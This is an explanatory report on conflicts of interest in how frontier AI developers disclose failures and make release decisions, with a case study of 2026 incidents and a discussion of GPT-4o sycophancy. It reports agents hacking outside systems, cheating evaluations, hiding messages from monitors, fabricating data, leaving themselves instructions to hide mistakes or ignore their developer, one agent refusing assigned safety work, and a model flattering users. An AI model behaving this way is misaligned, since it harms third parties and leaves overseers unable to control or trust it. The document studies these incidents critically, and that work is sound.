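# Conflicts of interest when AI developers report their own failures and decide on deployment

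## What is the conflict of interest when an AI developer reports on itself?

Companies that build AI systems are usually the first to know when one goes wrong. They hold the records of what the system did, judge how serious the failure was, and choose what to tell the public. They also earn money as long as the system keeps running. This gives them a conflict of interest, which exists when someone with a duty to judge or report fairly also gains from a particular answer, whether or not they act on that interest.

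A careful definition comes from medicine, where many doctors and researchers have financial ties to drug and device makers. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) divides the idea into three parts. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to protect, such as a patient's welfare or the honesty of a trial. The secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain, such as money, promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend. Most secondary interests are legitimate. The conflict is the set of circumstances that makes the secondary interest more likely to override the primary one. For an AI developer describing its own failure, the primary interest is an accurate account that lets other people protect themselves. The secondary interest is chiefly the income and market value that bad news would put at risk.

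The committee said that the term "conflict of interest" describes a situation and is not a judgment of anyone's character. It was responding to people accused of a conflict, who tend to say they would never let money sway them. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and trying to would mean prying into many small decisions. Judging people by their results doesn't help much either, because most of those who depend on the results can't assess them, and the few who can may manage it only after the damage has happened.

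A company commits fraud when it states what it knows to be false, makes an error when it looks honestly and gets the answer wrong, and is ignorant when it never had the information. A conflict of interest can lead to any of these or to none, and a developer with billions at stake may well publish an accurate report. Ignorance is the most difficult of the three to judge because a company decides for itself how hard to look.

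### What developers publish, and what they keep

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable of these models, among them Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally by customers or internally by the company's own staff. People outside the company may not see a failure that happens in internal deployment.

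Most of what the public learns about these models' safety comes from documents that the developers write. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks it tests and what it will do when a model reaches a limit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). The company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises to hold back a model that is too risky until it has adequate safeguards. The promise is voluntary, and the developer that wrote it can change it. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete reported that part of that definition was still missing when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied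 that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level.

A developer reports its tests of a model in a system card, usually at release. An incident report comes later and describes a single event. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it; a near miss could have caused harm but did not. Some incidents involve misalignment, where the system acted against the intentions of the people responsible for it, while others come from an ordinary bug or a malicious user. A self-report is an account of a system's failure by the organisation that ran it.

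An outsider would need the logs to check a self-report. Logs are the stored record of what the model received, what it produced and which commands it ran. The developer normally holds them and has legitimate reasons not to share them. They can contain customers' private data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and Brundage and colleagues accept that much safety information should stay confidential. Third-party evaluators, outside bodies that test a model or examine an incident with access granted by the developer, see some of this information. But they usually work under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings. An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by government to audit or certify developers, would in principle depend less on the developer's goodwill.

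Governments also have less information about frontier AI than the companies developing it, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They pointed out that the public databases of AI incidents recorded tangible harms from deployed systems but not near misses.

### From detection to disclosure

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) mentions a report of an OpenAI model breaching Australia's health-system database. In a hypothetical case of this kind, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands itself, gets into a computer it had no permission to enter, and nobody outside the company has complained yet. The developer then faces a series of decisions, and in each one the lenient choice is better for the developer, at least in the short run.

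An AI developer has to decide whether to look for failures in its own models. Searching logs takes computing power and skilled people, and both have other uses. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Wang and Soni report that the company estimated that safety work used roughly 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July 2026. A company that doesn't look for failures saves the expense and has nothing to report. A company that does look can still miss them, because models may detect that they are being tested, which Anthropic concedes significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

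If the company does find the break-in, it must still decide whether to count it as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents alongside events that did harm, but they found no agreed definition of an incident for AI as of July 2025. If the agent looked around and copied nothing, staff could therefore file the event as a near miss, a fault in the test set-up or a customer's misuse, and might be able to defend any of these labels. A milder label keeps the event out of the incident count and may keep it below a limit in the company's own safety framework. The National Academies committee observed that many decisions in medicine are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. When a decision is that close, a financial interest can change it even if nobody lies.

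The financial cost of responding to a failure is easiest to see when a developer stops the system. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026). A pause would therefore cut income immediately while many of its costs continued. The more lenient response is to keep the system running and add a filter or closer monitoring. This is sometimes the right choice, since an abrupt shutdown hurts customers who rely on the product, which is partly why the decision is hard for outsiders to judge.

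The developer also has to decide whom to tell about a failure. The news starts inside the company, and an undated document from Anthropic describes an emergency alerting system and a general forum where employees can raise safety concerns. From there it may go to the owner of the computer, a regulator, other developers or the public, and a wider audience means more people who might sue, investigate or cancel a contract. A reporting threshold is the legal or internal test an event must meet before somebody has to report it. A company that classifies an event as just below the threshold can keep it internal, and if many companies do so, the result is under-reporting, meaning that they report fewer events than occurred. Wei and Heim note that the prospect of fines can deter people from reporting to a regulator. One way to address this is a safe harbour, a rule that spares those who report promptly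 from some or all penalties.

Even a developer that fully intends to disclose a failure can benefit from delay. Investigators need time to get the facts right, and publishing a weakness before it is fixed invites others to exploit it. But waiting a few weeks can also let a product launch or share sale go ahead first. An outsider who knows only the dates of discovery and disclosure can't tell why the developer waited.

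Finally, the developer decides how much detail to include. An accurate summary can still leave out how many computers the agent entered, how long it took anyone to notice, or whether staff had seen warning signs. Omitting these details gives plaintiffs, regulators and competitors less information to use against the developer. Brundage and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety tests, noting that readers can rarely learn from public information the precise conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings.

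### How much money is involved

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, a November Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. That is roughly $185 million a day across the whole business, so pausing a single model would cost some fraction of it. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth had slowed from the previous quarter and that the company had returned to an operating loss.

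The spending commitments are much larger. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion of it due within twelve months. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, includes a Wall Street Journal breakdown of the cloud contracts. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion, however much computing it uses. But it held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold any shares to the public, so it could survive a week without sales.

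A disclosure that worries investors could easily cost more through a fall in the share price than through the pause that goes with it. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), another Associated Press story, carried by Korea JoongAng Daily, reports that Anthropic raised about $81 billion by offering 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at a price that valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, 2026) reports that investors including Google and Microsoft, which also supply Anthropic with computing, took part in a further $26 billion private sale. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, a one per cent fall in the share price erases $17.5 billion in market value, which is more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

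OpenAI is smaller by revenue and under more financial strain. It took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and was still making operating losses, according to Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas* (2026). Its computing commitments come to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, and its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story. After a lukewarm reception for its GPT-6.2 model, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. The company may list its shares in 2027, and bad news would be unwelcome in such a year, though the reporters do not connect the revenue shortfall with any safety decision.

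### How the stake reaches individuals

Many of the employees who classify a company's incidents own part of the company. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares at the offer price, or about $44 million each. An employee with an average holding loses about $440,000 on paper for every one per cent fall in the share price.

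The average overstates what most employees hold, because early hires own so much. Outside estimates of how the wealth is distributed differ. *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* (International Business Times, 2026) includes an estimate that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each, while Fore puts the number at 400 or more. The firmest figure is in Anthropic's own filing, which shows that people with stock options had $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results, so for some months the value of most of their stock depends on the share price. An engineer reading a log entry can hardly know whether it could move that price.

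The seven co-founders each hold about $19.9 billion and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge weakens the personal motive but doesn't remove it, because a founder who plans to give billions to charity still has more to give when the share price is higher.

OpenAI's staff have been able to sell shares without a public listing. More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report* (2026), and the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified to a stake of about $30 billion. The company bought back roughly $7 billion more from staff in August 2026, according to Rahmoune's *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (2026). Employees who sell have less money riding on the share price,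 but those who keep some shares still benefit if the next sale goes well.

### Other stakes, and reasons to be candid

Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate. The National Academies committee said that money is not necessarily more corrupting than ambition or reputation. The researcher who designed a safeguard may be the person best placed to explain why it failed, but may be reluctant to do so. The risk of lawsuits also matters, because a frank incident report would help anyone who sued the developer. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over harm from its models.

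Competition particularly affects release decisions. Anthropic describes a continuous run of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, and some analysts told Wang and Soni that no leading developer would slow down if doing so gave its rivals an advantage. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's position as wanting the whole industry to move together and not doing most of this pacing alone. That would make the release consistent with the essay but leave the commercial pressure unchanged.

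AI developers also have reasons to be candid about their failures. Anthropic says it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy systems. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* (2026), an analyst named Rolfes calls safety central to the company's brand and lists lost customer trust among the consequences of an AI failure. A business customer has good reason to leave if it learns from a newspaper about a problem its supplier had known about for months. Leaks are a real possibility in a company with thousands of employees, and an employee with $44 million can afford to resign and talk. Fore reports that Anthropic tries to hire people who care more about the work than the money, and such people may not stay at a company that hides its failures.

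Selling shares also brings a legal duty to disclose risks. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026). Mowshowitz still thought the company was playing the danger down. A general warning that models might misbehave does a company much less harm than an account of a specific incident. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful and to prefer that no developer's failures make the news.

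A developer's incentive to be candid about a failure is probably stronger when outsiders could find out. The owner of a hacked database, for example, has its own records and may go to the press. When a near miss happens inside the developer's own offices, there is no outside witness, and the only people who could report it own shares in the company.

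## Which failures have AI developers reported, and which came out another way?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems. Most of the break-ins happened while the companies were testing how well the models could hack. The developer was the first to disclose some of them, while a victim, a group of independent researchers or a news agency was the first to disclose the others.

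### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, and most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's side of it comes from that report.

The first signs came in May. OpenAI had given its agents access to an internal store of software packages so that they could install programs without going online. During training runs the agents began leaving one another notes in the store, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the year's incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, says the warning did not lead to an adequate response.

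On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, so it continued. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store, and it stopped working. On 5 July staff investigated and found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline that day, told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw on 6 July, and restarted hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

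The agents set up a new message board on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Hugging Face's defences detected the attack but failed to alert the staff on call. Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own systems, and on 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

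OpenAI later said that it had disclosed the incident publicly "the very next day". This is right counting from 20 July. The disclosure came 16 days after 5 July, when staff knew that agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network, and 24 days after the alert of 27 June. As far as OpenAI knew, there was no outside victim to warn on either of those earlier dates, and it told JFrog about the flaw within a day of finding the damage. But the agents had plainly gone beyond their limits, and the public did not learn until the August report that staff had seen this in June and let the test continue.

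OpenAI is candid in places in that report, admitting that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), picked out two more embarrassing details: the agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for this kind of behaviour. By then, though, the company was under a good deal of outside scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that week, and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents.

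*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's account doesn't include the exact prompt the agents received, or any of the real messages between agents that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's own account, published in July, had included lines of code and evidence from its systems. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decision of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July.

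### The German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents used it as another message board, where they swapped tips for cheating on their evaluation tasks and hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, documented the activity and counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents over roughly two months, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page.

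The editing stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. If so, someone at the company probably knew by about mid-July.

Reuters made the incident public on 4 September. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, though the employees had accused executives. Nolan points out that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity or what it had known. The claim of a cover-up therefore rests on people whose names and positions the public doesn't know, and OpenAI has answered only part of it.

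In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026), OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki incident because it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to discuss in system cards and other research publications. It said it had already described early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and it considered the wiki incident similar. It said it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which meant working with the victim at once and telling the public. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI did not think the wiki activity amounted to a security incident.

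This has some merit, since the agents didn't have to break into a wiki that anyone can edit, and the industry had no agreed standard for reporting such events. But the moderators had been cleaning up after OpenAI's agents since June, and a general remark in a system card would not have told them who was responsible. The label also made a large difference to disclosure. OpenAI disclosed the "security incident" a day after connecting it to its own agents, while the "misalignment" went unmentioned for weeks until a news agency wrote about it.

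Some officials may have heard earlier than the public. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when. The date would show whether OpenAI told the regulator before Reuters published the story. EU law gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most serious. In the US, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. The explanation about research publications fits this refusal less well, because the lawmakers had asked directly. But a company facing several investigations might refuse such a question on legal advice, whether or not it had anything to hide.

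Outsiders also revealed other cases. Global News reports that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched public records and found that agents had probed data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for weaknesses on three occasions between 25 May and 21 June. It linked two of the three to OpenAI's agents. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company did not consider any of this a breach, according to Mother Jones.

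### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. The search found three cases in which Claude models had got into real systems (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's own disclosure. A later review found a fourth case that the first search had missed, and Anthropic reported it on 9 September.

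In all four cases an outside partner had built the test, and the model's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic disclosed these cases itself, but apparently nobody there had noticed them until a rival's crisis prompted the company to look. The first search missed the fourth case, which suggests that one search is not always enough.

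Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure in the test set-up than a failure of alignment, partly because the models had stated in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, Lemieux and Abouzeid write, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased because the models had interpreted the evidence selectively, in a way that justified continuing. The second explanation is worse for Anthropic, because a badly configured test is easier to fix than a model that reasons this way. Publishing it shows that Anthropic does not always prefer the milder explanation, though the public had only the milder one for six weeks.

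In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said that one of its models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's model had done the same. The newspaper's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported their incidents months after they happened. Each company may have taken that long to discover what had happened, or disclosure may have become easier once OpenAI had gone first.

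Anthropic has also reported failures that outsiders were unlikely to discover. In one, an employee's agent started several helper agents, and one of these deleted other jobs running inside the company, probably by accident. In another, a Claude agent doing safety research declined part of its task and wrote its reasons in a shared notebook. Later agents read the notebook and also declined, and nobody noticed for three days. These cases are evidence against the idea that developers report failures only when they expect someone else to disclose them.

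The most informative figures came from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. It ran 122 hacking tests between 25 and 28 July, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35 runs. In one case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to approve its code. Because the institute also published the number of uneventful runs, readers can calculate that agents took unauthorized actions in about 8% of the tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid found no other source in their collection that allows this calculation.

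### OpenAI's new reporting rules

On 16 September, eleven days after confirming the wiki incident, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) along with six reports on individual cases. The framework is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". It had often waited until it had several cases to publish together, or had added them to the system card for a new model. It had sometimes done better, as in July, when it described at length the problems it had found with an unreleased model in use inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thought the problems serious but praised OpenAI for pausing the model's internal use and explaining why.

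Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026), OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. More complicated cases, especially those involving third parties, go on a slower track, which has no fixed deadline according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* (2026). The company may publish an initial notice before it has finished investigating, and it may withhold details for security or legal reasons. A published report should cover what happened, any resulting harm and how the company discovered the behaviour. If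 the reviewers decide against publishing, an employee who disagrees can take the matter to senior leadership.

The deadlines are an improvement, but they don't apply to the disclosures that could hurt OpenAI most. The company said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slow track, so the framework would have set no deadline for the most damaging disclosure of the year. Everyone who decides whether to publish works for OpenAI. An employee's final appeal is to the company's leadership, and the employees in the Reuters story accused executives of pressing them to keep quiet. Still, staff can cite a published deadline when a report is late.

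*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first six cases all came from unreleased models or from training. Two involve the summaries a model writes for itself so it can resume a long task. An unreleased model put unrelated instructions into 27 such summaries, including one to ignore messages from its developer. GPT-5.6 Sol left itself instructions to hide mistakes from users, and once proposed inventing missing historical data. Another model, asked about earnings in a California county, found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. In the remaining three cases, models uploaded files to public websites to cite them, passed messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate, and shared a workbook over the internet despite instructions to use only local files.

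OpenAI had previously been slow to disclose incidents. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026), a Romanian report, OpenAI found the county earnings case on 25 May, ten days after it happened, and the 27 altered summaries on 9 August, about three weeks after the fact. It discovered the GPT-5.6 Sol case on 9 July, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* (2026). The public learned of these three cases 114, 38 and 69 days after OpenAI did. A file upload from October 2025 seems to have gone unnoticed for seven months and then unreported for nearly four more.

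OpenAI said the six reports were individual instances and warned against using them to judge how often misalignment occurs. It also said they were not a complete account and did not reflect the full range or severity of what the framework covers. For the GPT-5.6 Sol case, however, it did give a rate. Its monitors found instructions of this kind in 2.15% of the summaries they checked during that model's training, and in 0.27% during the training of the later GPT-6 Astra.

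### Tens of thousands of cases

Ten days after OpenAI published its six reports, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. According to her unnamed sources, these were cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to leave a closed test environment or evade a monitor. METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 incidents.

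These figures differ so much mainly because they count different things. METR includes only documented cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The Axios figure includes failed attempts, and some of its cases come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Counting test results as incidents makes the record look more alarming.

Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, which inflates the count further because even a low rate of misbehaviour gives a large total. For example, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an adversarial test it could not complete without escaping. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts, all in a situation designed to provoke them.

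The total is troubling mainly because it shows how much outsiders can't see. Many of the incidents had not become public, some happened outside the laboratory, and Mills was told that the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands. The total is a poor measure of danger, because most of the incidents are not known to have done any real-world harm. Only the companies have the information needed to identify the few, among thousands, that deserve a public report.

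### What companies tell their investors

Companies with shares listed in the United States must also describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and they may be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. The commission has declined to write separate rules for AI.

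In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often companies tell investors about AI incidents in their filings. They matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents in a public database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 listed companies. For each incident, they read the company's filings over the following 12 months and recorded the strongest mention. They ranked disclosure of the incident itself highest, then disclosure of a lawsuit or other legal consequence, then general language about the same type of risk, and then nothing relevant. Companies disclosed seven of the 307 incidents.

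Seven is a very small number, but it doesn't show that companies broke the law or hid anything. A chatbot can seriously harm one person without affecting the profits of a company the size of Google, and then the filing rules don't require the company to disclose it. Securities law isn't meant to inform the public about AI failures, though the study measures how well it does so.

A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), sorted incidents and company filings into 24 types of risk and compared what each company had said before and after an incident. Of 1,901 incidents, half involved a type of risk that the company had mentioned neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. In another 44.5%, the company had warned of the risk both before and after. In only 5.2% did the company add the risk afterwards, so a failure rarely led to a new warning.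 Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors of that type of risk. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, but Alphabet's filings before and after mentioned no matching risk.

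Two versions of Anthropic's language model Claude did most of the sorting, although the main one agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. The result also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they counted a warning about any AI harm as a match, the share of incidents with no warning fell from 50% to 26%.

Neither study provides much information about the companies behind this year's break-ins, because OpenAI is still private and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, proposes reversing legal changes from 2012 that let large private firms stay outside public reporting, and adding AI incidents to the events that listed companies must report promptly. OpenAI would then have to report publicly, but only material incidents would count, and a few volunteers deleting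 pages from a German wiki would hardly matter to an investor in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

### Missing cases and unknown motives

Criminologists call the crimes that never reach official records the "dark figure". Lemieux and Abouzeid borrow the term for AI incidents and give several examples of counts that are certainly too low. OpenAI's monitors checked only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Anthropic does not monitor all of its own staff's use of its models. Victims miss things too. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company later recovered. Transluce moved the date of the earliest known activity by the agents in its investigation from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. OpenAI has said it will need months to go through its logs, and it has been notifying dozens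 of third parties.

The two researchers could study only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed. Their summary of the evidence has 16 entries, some covering several incidents. For 11 of the entries, a developer's own account is the only primary source. They say that a collection like this cannot show how common such behaviour is. It is also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. On their reading, California's reporting requirement excludes nearly all of these incidents, so the law would not have filled many of the gaps.

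The companies' motives are harder to establish than the number of incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that disclosure was slower than he would have liked because the company was trying to balance transparency against the need to understand an enormous quantity of logs and work with the organisations affected. That is plausible for the cases that emerged in late September, but it doesn't explain the wiki, which OpenAI says it left out because it had already reported similar behaviour. The decision of 27 June also has an ordinary explanation. The staff on call saw agents misbehaving inside a research network and knew of no victim. Stopping the test would have delayed work on a model, but no public evidence suggests this influenced them.

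Either a company protecting its revenue or one with no financial stake could have made each of these choices. The employees who spoke to Reuters come closest to direct evidence, but they described pressure to keep quiet, and the executives may have had reasons other than money. OpenAI holds the messages between those executives and their staff from July and August, which would be much better evidence.

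## Have commercial stakes changed decisions to release, keep running or pause AI systems?

Outsiders know more about a few of OpenAI's product decisions than about how it handled the break-ins of 2026. The company has reviewed one mistaken decision in writing, and employees have described that one and several others to reporters. Most of the evidence is about OpenAI, perhaps only because its staff talk to journalists more readily than other developers' staff do.

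### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. The model could also feed users' anger and encourage them to act on impulse, which OpenAI later acknowledged as a safety concern.

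OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before release. The model did well in automated tests of its behaviour and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. But some expert testers, experienced staff who chat with each new model before release, thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it couldn't measure the problem. The company went with the users' positive reactions and released the model, which it has since said was the wrong decision.

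The commercial side of the decision emerged later in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI chose. Return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Turley recalled that when OpenAI began tracking usage in 2023, colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product at all.

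The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the release. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results, but if it did, the people making the decision knew that the problem was sycophancy.

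After users complained, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday night, three days after the release began, and started restoring the previous version the next day. It blamed a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. It also promised to let testers' doubts block future releases, even when A/B tests looked good.

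The late March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Altman said at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. This decision probably mattered more than the April release, because the April update lasted only a few days, while GPT-4o remained the default until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Nobody can tell from this count how many of the crises a less sycophantic model would have prevented. The improvements in maths and coding also benefited users as well as OpenAI.

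### Bringing GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o without notice. Its successor, GPT-5, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The older models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5, according to Willison (2025), who blogs about software and AI. Users protested loudly and some cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Within days Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

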